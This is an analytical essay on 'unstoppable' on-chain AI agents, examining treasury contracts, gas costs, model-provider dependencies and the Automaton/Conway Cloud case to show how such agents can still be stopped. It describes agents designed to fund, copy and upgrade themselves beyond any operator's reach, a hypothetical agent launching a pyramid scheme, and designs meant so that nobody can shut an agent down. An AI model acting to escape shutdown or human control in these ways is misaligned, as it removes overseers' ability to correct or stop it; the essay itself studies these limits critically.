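# Unstoppable Funds and Stoppable Judgment in On-Chain AI Agents

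## What "unstoppable agent" claims say, and the parts an agent is made of

An on-chain AI agent is an AI system whose money is held on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. Its AI model repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and passes it on for execution. These agents trade tokens, post on social media and manage funds. The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, which *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes as a chatbot that ran its own Twitter account and crypto wallet and became a crypto millionaire. It appeared in June 2024. By that December, according to the paper, the total market value of such agents had reached $10 billion.

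Some builders and writers call these agents unstoppable, or come close to it. Ritual, which sells infrastructure for agents, promises that an agent can rent its own hardware, so that "no single company can switch it off". The developer Sigil advertises an open-source agent, Automaton, with the words "No human operator required". In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design piece built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, the permanence of a blockchain "becomes the guarantee that nobody can stop what nobody owns".

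The argument for an "unstoppable agent" is that nobody can stop the agent because nobody can seize or alter its money. The premise is about entries in a ledger and the conclusion is about a running process, so the argument needs a further premise to connect them. The more careful versions supply one. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that launches a pyramid scheme on a blockchain after someone tells it to increase its holdings. The scheme alone would be technically hard to dismantle. The paper concludes that there would be "no way in principle" to take down either the scheme or the agent, but only for the case where the agent itself is decentralized.

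The sales pitches are conditional too. Ritual's agent can run forever "as long as it pays its own bills", and Automaton "stops existing" if it cannot pay. Running out of money is therefore one way an agent can stop, and finding the others requires knowing what an agent is made of.

### The parts

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together. Each computer checks every new entry against the same rules, and an entry counts only once enough of them agree on it. People and programs add to the record by sending transactions, which are signed requests to move money or run code. The better chains are very hard to take offline. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic initiative IC3, reports that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other chains have had repeated outages.

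A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run identically by every computer that maintains the chain. A treasury contract, as the term is used here, is a smart contract that holds an agent's funds and sets the conditions under which they move. A contract is immutable if no one can change its code after deployment under the chain's ordinary rules. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that no one, including the original deployer, can modify or end a contract unless its design gives someone that power, as some designs do.

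A private key is a long secret number. Whoever has it can produce signatures that anyone can check and nobody else can forge, and the chain treats a valid signature as an order from the account's holder. A wallet is the software or device that keeps such keys and signs with them. The money itself is recorded on the chain, not in the wallet. Anyone who knows the key to an ordinary account can therefore control that account, and the chain cannot distinguish between a person, a company's server and an AI agent's program.

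A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted so that a computer can use them to continue a piece of text sensibly. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The parameters do nothing by themselves. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent by feeding it information, reading its answer, carrying out whatever the answer calls for, and starting again. Each pass through this loop requires new inference, which must run on a machine and which someone must pay for.

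That machine's owner may be able to read secrets the agent is supposed to keep, such as a private key. The usual remedy is an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program the enclave is running.

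Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* shows how the two fit together. The developers wanted to prove that no human was secretly typing an AI's posts, so they handed the agent's email and Twitter accounts to an enclave, which kept the credentials where the developers could never access them. They also published the code, so anyone can rebuild the program, compute its measurement (a kind of fingerprint) and compare it with the one in the attestation. If they match, the enclave is running the published program and no other. This protects against meddling but much less against being shut down, since an owner who cannot see into the enclave can still unplug the computer that runs it.

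### One decision in six steps

An agent might give small grants to people who maintain free software, using money that donors have put into an immutable treasury contract. The contract pays out at most one grant a week, up to a fixed ceiling, and only on an order that passes its check. In the simplest version, the contract checks for a signature from one particular key.

1. Something wakes the agent. On Monday morning a timer on a rented server starts the program. This happens off the chain, and it has to: a contract on Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, runs only when a transaction reaches it, so it cannot set its own alarm.
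2. The program reads data. It looks up the treasury's balance and the past grants, which are on the chain, and collects the new applications from a website, which is not. The reading itself takes place off the chain.
3. A model chooses. The program hands the applications to a language model together with its standing instructions, and inference returns an answer: fund the ninth applicant, 400 dollars. This too is off the chain.
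4. The choice gets its authorisation. The program turns the answer into a payment order and the key signs it, perhaps inside an enclave, perhaps at a company that signs on request. Still off the chain.
5. The transaction travels to the chain. Somebody pays a fee and sends the signed order to the network, whose computers put it into the common record. This step starts off the chain and ends on it.
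6. The contract pays. It checks the signature, the ceiling and the date, and moves the money. This happens entirely on the chain.

The guarantee that nobody can alter the contract covers the sixth step. It doesn't cover four of the others at all, and it covers the fifth only partly. The contract also receives very little information about what happened before an order arrived. If no order arrives one week, the model may have rejected every application or somebody may have switched off the server, and the chain looks the same in both cases.

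Hu and Rong divide the agent differently, into six layers of infrastructure: physical cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, marketplaces that rent out strangers' hardware, enclaves, and the agent proper with its model, memory and keys. They write that an agent "inherits protection from each layer while remaining vulnerable to failures at any layer". The vulnerability matters more than the protection. If the grant agent needs all six steps to make a payment, a nearly indestructible sixth step doesn't make up for a fragile third one, and the agent is as easy to stop as its weakest step.

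Hu and Rong rate Truth Terminal's independence as partial. It held its Bitcoin on a chain but posted on a platform that could suspend its account at any time. They rate Spore.fun, whose agents keep their keys in enclaves and can launch successors, as close to the maximum because, they say, even the original developers cannot terminate a running agent. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because developers are only one of the parties an agent relies on.

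### Two kinds of autonomy, and automation

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which AI researchers and blockchain developers use to mean different things. In a chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues separate these meanings and dispute the idea that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on its own perception and learning instead of strictly following prewritten rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous if it withstands tampering, censorship and shutdown, a property the survey calls execution autonomy. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down the servers they run on.

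According to the survey, a wallet lets an agent trade and pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction, but it does not make the model smarter or its server harder to turn off. Conventional finance can offer the same automation, and AI agents already use it that way. Allen and colleagues do see one real advantage in blockchains: the network treats an agent's payments the same as a person's and is hard to pressure into blocking them.

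In the grant example, the treasury contract has plenty of execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy, while the model has the reverse. Calling the whole assembly an "unstoppable agent" implies that it has both, although no single part does. Hu and Rong make nearly the same distinction in other terms, using "sovereignty" for resistance to shutdown, and also observe that an agent can have much of one kind and little of the other.

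Ritual argues that money buys execution autonomy: the agent pays for its own hardware, and if one provider stops, "it can pay another and carry on". The argument has some merit, but the timing of the payment matters a great deal. Once the first provider shuts the agent down, the program that would pay a second one is no longer running, so the balance stays unspent unless a copy is already running elsewhere or some person or service steps in. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the prospect of self-supporting agents very seriously, but they write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that a shutdown can disable an agent that has money but only one host "irrespective of its balance". Consistent with this, Allen and colleagues define an "unstoppable autonomous agent" as one that nobody can shut down, and mention a crypto wallet only among the optional extras.

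### Four things "stop" can mean

Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when something must "stop, change, or be ended". Someone who can do one of these may be unable to do another. Including control of the money, there are four separate interventions: freezing the funds, halting the decisions, changing who or what decides, and preventing revival.

Funds can sometimes be frozen even when the treasury contract is immutable. Circle and Tether, which issue the leading dollar-pegged tokens, can and do freeze tokens at the request of sanctions authorities, as Allen and colleagues note. In an extreme case, a chain's users can also agree to rewrite its history, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO. The remaining three senses concern the agent's judgment, and an agent may be vulnerable in all three even if its money is perfectly safe.

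Halting the decisions means that no further orders reach the contract. For the grant agent, this happens if any one of the first five steps fails. Hu and colleagues name two parties who can halt an ordinary agent's decisions. Its owner can end it at any moment, and the company that runs the model on its own computers can ban the account or retire the interface the agent calls. An unpaid server bill can also halt the decisions without anyone intending it.

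Changing who or what decides is harder to notice, because the grants continue. Someone may edit the standing instructions, the model's provider may replace one version with another, or a new person may get hold of the signing key. The contract still receives a valid signature and pays. Hu and Fangting imagine this happening slowly after the owner has died, as successive models replace one another and memories accumulate, until the goal the owner wrote no longer describes what the agent does. Nothing on the chain records the owner's death. For donors who gave because they trusted a particular model with particular instructions, an agent that has changed this way has arguably been stopped, even if the payments continue on schedule.

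Preventing revival is the hardest task for anyone who wants the agent gone. In Hu and Fangting's account, an agent that runs out of money is only bankrupt, and anyone can revive it by adding funds to its wallet, even decades later. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) rely on the same feature to design an agent that executes a dead person's will, which a grandchild or a stranger may fund at any time. They contrast this agent with today's commercial chatbots of the dead, which shut down when a server bill goes unpaid.

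But a top-up revives an agent only if money was the one thing missing. Suppose the grant agent's signing key existed only in an enclave on a machine that has since been destroyed. The treasury still requires that key, and nobody can change the contract to accept another, so nobody can spend the money. Suppose instead that the key survives, along with the code, the instructions and a saved copy of the memory. Then anyone who has them can restart the agent, even years later, and a person who wanted to end it permanently would have had to destroy every copy.

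## What a treasury contract can and cannot do by itself

The pseudocode below sketches the treasury contract from the grant example, leaving out the details a computer would need. This version adds a fixed list of recipients to the earlier rules and keeps its money in a dollar-pegged token.

```
SET ONCE, AT DEPLOYMENT
  DECIDER      the account whose orders count (the agent's key)
  RECIPIENTS   the accounts of forty software maintainers
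  CAP          500 dollars
  INTERVAL     7 days

STORED, AND CHANGED ONLY BY pay
  last_paid    the time of the latest payment

pay(recipient, amount):
  require  the caller is DECIDER
  require  recipient is in RECIPIENTS
  require  amount is at most CAP
  require  now is at least INTERVAL after last_paid
  last_paid = now
  send amount to recipient
```

Each "require" line is a test. If any test fails, the whole call fails and no money moves. Real contracts use these tests too. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's public documentation, gives the code for a cupcake vending machine that anyone can buy from but only its owner can refill.

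Anyone can send money to this treasury, but money can leave only through `pay`, so the guarantee is mostly a limit on damage. A thief who steals the agent's key can't send himself anything unless he is already on the list. The worst he can do is give 500 dollars a week, or 26,000 dollars a year, to maintainers who haven't earned it. The same limit applies if the model starts making terrible choices. A court can order the original developer to redirect the funds, but the developer has no more power over them than anyone else.

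The same rigidity is also a drawback, because nobody can add a forty-first maintainer, raise the cap after ten years of inflation or name a new decider. If a maintainer loses the key to their account, the account stays on the list and any grant sent there can't be recovered.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the contract's code stays the same but the rules for running it can change. Ethereum charges for every operation in units called gas, and its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, raises the price of creating and reading stored data. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) replayed past transactions under the new prices. Most had the same result, but a few failed even with far more gas, typically because a contract's code included a fixed gas amount.

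CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that developers called off a test of the upgrade in October 2026 after the security firm ChainSecurity raised this problem. One Ethereum Foundation developer estimated that around 15,000 contracts were at risk. The developers kept the main price change and set a new test for 15 December, and they expect the upgrade to reach the main network in late January or early February 2027. Teams that can still change their contracts have until 15 December to fix critical problems and until 10 January to fix the rest. If the last line of an immutable treasury contract relies on an amount of gas that is no longer enough, its money could be stuck permanently even though nobody changed the code.

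### A fixed program that matters

A fixed program can still have important effects. An automated market maker is a contract that swaps one token for another at a price it calculates by formula. The simplest kind holds two tokens and accepts any trade that keeps the product of their balances constant. Suppose it holds 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 300,000 dollars, so the product is 30 million. A trader who puts in 10 ether raises the ether balance to 110. The dollar balance must then fall to about 272,727, so the trader receives about 27,273 dollars, ignoring fees. The pool's price for one ether drops from 3,000 dollars to about 2,479, and the next trader gets that price.

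In automated market making, nobody sets the price or approves the trade. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists it among the most mature uses of blockchains, but classes the contracts that run it as rule-bound, unlike AI agents that can reason about open-ended tasks.

Market makers work well as contracts partly because they need little. Traders call the contract because they want to trade, the formula uses only the contract's own balances, and the arithmetic takes a few instructions. A treasury that gives grants on merit has none of these advantages. It needs somebody to call it, facts from outside the chain, and far more computation than a chain can provide.

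### Somebody has to call

The treasury can't start a transaction by itself, because only an account with a private key can do that and, as *Ethereum accounts* explains, a contract has no key. Even if the treasury had a rule to divide 1,000 dollars among the maintainers on the first of every month, no money would be paid out until somebody called the contract.

Automation networks sell these calls. In the older automation service from Chainlink, a company that supplies blockchains with data and other services, the developer writes one function that checks whether action is due and another that acts. The network's computers repeatedly simulate the first function off the chain, where it costs no gas. When the check shows that action is due, they send a transaction that runs the second function.

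An automation network can stop calling a contract by dropping the customer or closing the service. In May 2026, Chainlink announced that the two versions of its automation service would end on 30 June and 31 July, with planned interruptions of up to 24 hours before then, and directed customers to a successor. OpenZeppelin (2025), a blockchain security company, gave a year's notice that it would close its hosted Defender platform on 1 July 2026. Hoogenkamp (2025), the product manager, explained that customers could instead run open-source versions of the platform's tools on their own machines.

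Such closures hardly matter for a function that anyone may call, because another network can make the call, or one of the maintainers can for the price of the gas. They matter a great deal if the contract accepts calls from only one address. Defender also signed transactions for its customers, and according to KeeperHub's *Migrate from OpenZeppelin Defender*, a competitor's guide, customers couldn't take their private keys with them and had to create new ones. The owner of an adjustable contract can register the new key, but the grant treasury has no way to do that. If its decider had been a Defender key, the closure would have locked in all the remaining money, and the treasury could have paid out at most 26,000 dollars during the year's notice.

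### Getting the call onto the chain

A caller also needs a way to reach the network. Few programs run their own node, one of the computers that maintain the chain. Most send transactions through a node provider, a company that runs nodes and relays its customers' requests, and a provider can refuse to relay them. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and the large providers Infura and Alchemy then blocked requests to its contracts. The contracts still worked for anyone who reached them another way. An agent can guard against this fairly cheaply with a second provider or its own node, as long as someone sets this up before the first provider cuts the agent off.

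Next, the transaction needs a place in a block, the batch of entries that Ethereum adds to its record every 12 seconds. The parties who assemble blocks can leave a transaction out, but others soon get their turn, so keeping it out for good would take nearly all of them. Ethereum's developers have a plan, called FOCIL, to make exclusion harder. A changing group of validators (the participants who vote on blocks) would list the pending transactions they can see, and the other validators would vote against a block that omitted those transactions without good reason.

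The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (April 2026) named FOCIL as the main feature of the upgrade after Glamsterdam, but that is no longer certain. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that at a November meeting, one prominent researcher wanted to drop FOCIL so that developers could focus on protecting Ethereum's cryptography against quantum computers and AI. The meeting ended without a decision.

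Many agents operate on cheaper secondary chains, which process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum. On these chains, an operator called a sequencer usually decides which transactions to include and in what order. A single company runs the sequencer on most of them, so if it ignores an account or goes offline, no competing operator produces the next block.

The usual remedy is forced inclusion. The sender submits the transaction to a special contract on the underlying chain, and the secondary chain's rules require it to be included after a set delay, even if the sequencer leaves it out. The delay is about half a day under the standard settings of Optimism's software and about a day on Arbitrum, two leading designs.

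A day's delay is harmless for a weekly grant, but an agent trying to sell before a price falls may lose the trade. Forced inclusion also only delivers orders that have been signed, so it can't help an agent whose model is gone or whose key nobody can use. On many secondary chains, a company or a small council can still change the chain's rules, including the rule about forced inclusion, so an "immutable" treasury there depends on their restraint.

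### Facts from outside

Contracts can read only what is already on the chain. *Oracles*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, explains why. Every node runs the same code and has to reach the same result. If a contract asked a website for the price of ether, two nodes asking moments apart might get different answers and then disagree about who owned what.

An oracle gets around this by fetching the fact once and recording it on the chain, where every node reads the same entry. Typically, a contract publishes a request, and a program outside the chain looks up the answer and sends it back in a transaction. The contract still depends on the source being accurate. As Allen and colleagues point out, an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

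The grant treasury doesn't need a separate oracle because its decider reads the applications. The decider is itself a kind of oracle, and a very powerful one, whose reports are instructions such as "pay the ninth applicant 400 dollars". If the donors had also wanted the contract to check that a maintainer had released new software in the past three months, the contract would need somebody to report releases, and that person could block every grant by not reporting.

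Using several reporters makes a contract less dependent on any one of them. The sample contract in *Oracles* names three and accepts an answer once two agree, so it still works if one disappears but gets no answer if two do. The protection is weaker if all the reporters depend on the same website, or if one company runs the whole service and can close it. Chainlink, for example, retired Functions, a product that fetched outside data and ran computations for contracts, with an end date of 30 June 2026.

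A contract might depend on a question that a simple lookup can't answer, such as whether news reports show that an event took place. A language model behind an oracle could read the reports and answer. Allen and colleagues discuss this in connection with contracts that pay people for wrongdoing. They propose that the oracle's model refuse to serve a contract if abuse seems likely. Because a single question may look innocent, they suggest also giving the model the code of the contract that sent it.

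The survey acknowledges that such a model will sometimes refuse legitimate contracts and sometimes serve abusive ones, and that somebody might set up a rival oracle without such safeguards. A rival would help creators of new contracts more than creators of existing ones, because an immutable contract that names one oracle can't switch to another. A refusal therefore stops such a contract for as long as the refusal lasts, even if the contract is a harmless grant treasury that the model has misjudged.

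### What it would cost to put the model on the chain

One way to remove the outside decider would be to run the model inside the contract. This is possible in principle, since a language model is mostly multiplication and addition. But every node has to repeat the computation, so Ethereum strictly limits how much computation a block can contain.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, which is mid-sized by current standards. It writes one token at a time, "token" here meaning a word or part of a word and not a coin. For each token, the computer multiplies roughly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 7×10^10 multiply-adds. In *Opcodes for the EVM*, the price list for Ethereum's basic instructions, a multiplication costs 5 gas and an addition 3. That gives:

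- 7×10^10 multiply-adds × 8 gas = 5.6×10^11 gas per token
- 5.6×10^11 gas ÷ 6×10^7 gas per block ≈ 9,300 full blocks
- 9,300 blocks × 12 seconds ≈ 31 hours

Ethereum's block limit rose to 60 million gas in November 2025, after more than half of the validators had signalled approval, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. The Ethereum Foundation says the new prices in the Glamsterdam upgrade must come before any further increase, and the upgrade's documentation page, *Glamsterdam*, mentions a future floor of 200 million. At 200 million gas per block, the model would take a little over nine hours to write one token. Reading a token takes about as much gas as writing one, so at today's limit the model would need almost 18 years to read 5,000 tokens of grant applications.

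Even this assumes that the agent could buy every block, which it couldn't, because Ethereum raises its base fee by an eighth after each full block. A hundred full blocks in a row, or twenty minutes' worth, would multiply the fee by about 130,000. The fee holds steady only when blocks are half full on average. At that rate, each token would take twice as long, about 62 hours, even if the agent's transactions were the only ones.

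The estimate also leaves things out, most of which would raise the total. It counts the arithmetic but not fetching the numbers. Reading one number from the contract's working memory uses at least 3 gas, plus about 3 more to specify where it is. Each multiplication needs two numbers, so fetching alone more than doubles the total.

The parameters also have to be stored. At one byte each, they take up 70 gigabytes, and a single contract can hold about 24 kilobytes, so the model would fill nearly three million contracts. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas* sets the planned charge for new permanent data at 1,530 gas per byte. Storing the model would take about 1.1×10^14 gas, roughly 190 times the gas needed for the arithmetic for one token. It would also use more than half of the yearly growth in the whole network's data that the new prices are meant to allow, which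 is 120 GiB (about 129 gigabytes).

The work wouldn't fit into one transaction either. Ethereum's previous upgrade, Fusaka, capped the gas a single transaction may use, as Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* notes. The cap is about 16.8 million gas, so somebody would have to split the arithmetic for one token into more than 33,000 transactions and save the intermediate results between them.

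Some of the omissions would reduce the computation. Ethereum's instructions operate on 256-bit numbers, while a model's parameters need 8 bits or fewer. A programmer could pack several small numbers into one large one and multiply them in one operation, which might cut the arithmetic several-fold. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Neither saving comes close to making the scheme practical.

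By the same count, a small model with one million parameters uses about 8 million gas per pass, which fits into a single transaction if the overhead stays low. It might sort transactions into suspicious and ordinary, but it couldn't judge grant applications. A model capable of that has to run outside an ordinary Ethereum contract, though some other chains are built to run models, and checking a large model's output on a chain can take less gas than running the model there.

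### When the decider goes silent

If a decider outside the contract goes silent, the contract can detect this only crudely, by comparing the current time with the time of the last payment. A long gap could mean that the decider has stopped running, or that it is still running but has approved no payments, so a careful design would also let it send an occasional signal that moves no money. What the contract does when those signals stop depends on rules written before deployment.

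The pseudocode above has no such rule, so the funds lock. Donors can still pay in, but nobody can pay out. Ethereum's documentation recommends multisignature contracts to protect against the loss of a single key. A contract that requires any four of seven signatures, for example, still works after three keys are lost. This helps much less if all seven keys sign whatever one model decides and that model is gone.

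Locking has one real merit, which is that nobody gets the money by silencing the agent. The second option, a default rule, gives that up:

```
settle():
  require  now is at least 180 days after the last sign of life
  divide the balance equally among RECIPIENTS
```

Anyone may call `settle`, and the maintainers have good reason to. If the treasury holds a million dollars, each of the forty receives $25,000, fifty times the largest grant the agent could have given them, so they would profit from a long server failure. Returning the money to the donors instead would give the donors the same temptation. Like the rest of the contract, the default is fixed, so it divides the money equally even if half of the maintainers are no longer active.

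If the waiting period is shorter than an ordinary outage, or than the forced-inclusion delay on a secondary chain, a working agent can lose its treasury because its sign of life arrived late. A very long period leaves the money idle for years after a real failure.

The third option hands control to somebody the contract names in advance:

```
take_over(new_decider):
  require  the caller is FALLBACK
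  require  now is at least 180 days after the last sign of life
  DECIDER = new_decider
```

This is probably the sensible choice for donors who mainly want the grants to continue, but it also changes who is in charge. The obvious fallback is the people who built the agent, and they often run its server or pay for its model too. If so, they can switch the agent off, wait 180 days and appoint themselves. So even if they never intervene, the agent decides only for as long as they're content with its decisions.

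A fallback that cannot silence the agent has less power, but may still end up deciding what happens to most of the money. The cap that protects donors from a bad model also limits the agent to 500 dollars a week, so it would need more than 38 years to spend a million dollars. If its server fails for good after two years, the agent will have given away at most 52,000 dollars, and the fallback will choose who decides about the remaining 948,000.

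The donors could name a second AI agent as the fallback to avoid relying on people. But that agent also needs a model, a machine and a key, and may have stopped working by the time it is needed. The contract needs a rule for that case too. However many agents the donors name, the last fallback has to be a person or group, a fixed rule, or a lock on the funds.

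## The model: who runs it and who can withdraw it

In the grant example, only the third step, where a language model picks the recipient, calls for judgment. The agent can use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and is reached through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The strongest models are available only from their providers, who can refuse an agent's requests, withdraw the model or replace it.

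### One call to a hosted model

On Monday morning the agent's program sends the provider a request containing an API key, the name of a model, the standing instructions and the week's applications. The API key works like a password for the customer's account and is separate from the private key that signs payments.

The provider first checks the API key. The key is tied to the account of a person or company that accepted the provider's terms, and the provider can suspend that account. Providers also refuse customers because of their location or ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under a rule like that, an agent can lose its model if a firm from an unsupported region buys a majority of its owner's business.

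The account also needs credit, so somebody has to convert some of the treasury's tokens into credit with the provider, and that conversion can fail too. OpenAI's incident log *Issues with buying API credits and updating limits* (2025) records that customers had trouble buying credits for about nine hours in May 2025. IsDown's *Some users are unable to purchase additional API credits* (2026) records an Anthropic billing fault in January 2026 that delayed both new credit and the automatic cut-off at zero. Customers who had just paid might have stayed locked out, and customers who had run out of credit might have kept their access for a while.

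The provider also screens the agent's requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, blocks or redirects sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on these safeguards. That data would include the grant agent's applications.

The model name in the request can refer to one dated version or to whatever version the provider currently assigns to that name. Providers eventually retire dated versions. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, announced in April that it would remove the model from its API, and did so in July. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the parameters of its public models for as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model could come back, but only if Anthropic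 chose to run it.

The reply usually carries the name of the model that wrote it. The agent has to take this label on trust, and the label doesn't cover everything that affects the answer. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. At the worst hour, this affected about 16 percent of requests for that model, and customers' programs could not easily detect it.

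### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it thought it was a mistake, so an agent can lose its model even when the provider wants to keep serving it.

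In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions moved to the customer's default model or to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. But programs' requests to Fable 5 through the API failed, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026).

If the grant agent had used Fable 5 with no fallback model, it would have missed Monday 15, 22 and 29 June. The treasury contract doesn't carry missed weeks forward, so up to 1,500 dollars would have stayed in the treasury.

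The government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 18 days after losing it by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that Anthropic had changed the service slightly, adding a filter against one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) adds that the service would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A grant agent that judges free software might well ask its model to review an applicant's code. It could have kept requesting Fable 5 while Opus 4.8 did part of the work.

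The same summer, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An agent known only by its wallet address would have trouble becoming one.

Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that users control themselves, took the episode as proof that a government can switch off a leading model for everyone overnight. That's true of the two models, but Anthropic's other models and those of other companies kept working. An agent with a rule for choosing a substitute would have switched to another model and kept running.

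### A new decision-maker with the old key

Suppose the builder did write such a rule, and the program switched to Opus 4.8 on 15 June. It doesn't miss a Monday, and the contract pays the ninth applicant 400 dollars. Fable 5 might have preferred the fourth applicant, but nothing on the chain shows that a different model made the choice.

For donors who wanted sensible grants from any competent model, replacing the model doesn't seem to stop the agent. The agent is the whole arrangement, and a charity doesn't close when it replaces the person who reads the applications. A newer model may even do the job better.

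When a charity replaces a reader, its board chooses the new one, knows what the charity is for and can dismiss someone who does badly. A model provider, by contrast, changes versions because of cost, safety or a government order, and probably doesn't know that the treasury exists. The immutable contract has no board that could object. Donors who had tested one particular model, and liked how it treated obscure but important software, no longer get what they were paying for.

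Somebody could partly measure how much the donors have lost by giving both models the same fifty weeks of past applications and counting how often the models choose differently. One disagreement would hardly matter, but 25 would mean that half of the grants now depend on a judgment that no donor examined. This test needs both models, so it has to happen before the provider retires the old one.

Catalini, Crowley and colleagues, in *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, describe the same weakness in communities that vote on a blockchain and let AI carry out the results. If one provider can update the model, they argue, the votes matter little, because "whoever controls the model ultimately controls the outcome". That overstates the provider's power over the grant treasury, where the cap and the fixed list of recipients limit the damage a bad model can do as much as they limit a thief's.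 The claim is much more accurate for an agent that is allowed to trade its whole balance.

A builder can avoid most unannounced changes by requesting a dated version of the model, but the agent then halts when the provider retires that version. If the builder uses a general name instead, the agent keeps running, but the provider chooses the replacement model. If each model stayed available for two years, the agent would go through about nineteen of them in the 38 years it needs to spend a million dollars.

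### Automaton and Conway Cloud

Automaton, an open-source agent that its developer advertises as needing no human operator, shows how many parties can stand between an agent and its model. On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen announced on X that he had created the first AI that paid its own way, improved itself and copied itself with no person involved. He argued that models were already intelligent enough but lacked permission, because a person still had to open the accounts and approve the payments.

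The README (the introductory file that comes with the code) for Conway Research's *Automaton* explains how the agent does without those approvals. When somebody first starts the program, it generates an Ethereum wallet. It then signs a message with the wallet's private key to prove that it controls the wallet, and receives an API key. The person supplies a name, a first set of instructions and their own address as creator. The agent then runs in a loop, and a second program runs regularly to check the agent's health and credit.

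The credit balance determines how the agent runs:

- **Normal:** it uses a leading model and has all its functions.
- **Low compute:** it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks.
- **Critical:** it does as little inference as possible while it looks for income.
- **Dead:** the balance is zero and the agent stops.

An automaton changes its own decision-maker without any provider interfering. When it runs short of money, it switches to a weaker model, just when it most needs a good idea. It also upgrades by adopting newly released models. According to Cookie (2026), in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*, some critics therefore dismissed its "evolution" as little more than updating software packages and models.

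The README also sets out a "constitution" of three laws that the agent isn't allowed to edit. The first forbids harming people. AEI's *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* asks what enforces the laws once an agent has rewritten the loop that reads them. Changing the model raises a similar problem, since two models can act differently on the same law.

All of this runs on Conway Cloud, Wen's own service, which rents out machines and sells access to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. The agent never deals with the makers of these models, because its requests go through a server that Conway controls and that holds the model companies' API keys, according to OKX's unsigned post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*. The post compares the open-source program to a body and the closed service to the system that keeps it alive.

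| Part | In the February 2026 version | What replacing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Open source, free to copy and change | Nothing; anyone can run a copy on their own computer |
| Wallet | The program generates it at first start | A new wallet is easy to make, but the agent's money and registered identity belong to the old one |
| API key | Conway issues it to the wallet | A key or payment arrangement with another supplier |
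| Model | One of several that Conway sells | Choosing another from Conway's list |
| Conway Cloud | Supplies machines, inference and credit | Rewriting the code that calls Conway, and finding other suppliers |

Automatons don't depend on any single model company. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, they could use GPT or Kimi. But every automaton that runs as the README describes depends on Conway, which depends on its accounts with the model companies. Anthropic could cut all of these automatons off from Claude by suspending Conway's account, without identifying any of them. The June order would have been especially awkward for a service like Conway, which asks its customers for no identification and so can't tell which automatons belong to foreign nationals.

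An automaton can edit its own source code, so it might switch itself to another model supplier, but only while it still has a working model.

It wasn't clear that the agents were earning enough to cover their costs either. In an interview on 19 February, Wen said that thousands of them were running. He was buying server credits 1,000 dollars at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He wouldn't say which ways of earning money worked, saying that traders don't reveal theirs. That may be true, but it means outsiders can't check whether any automaton covered its costs.

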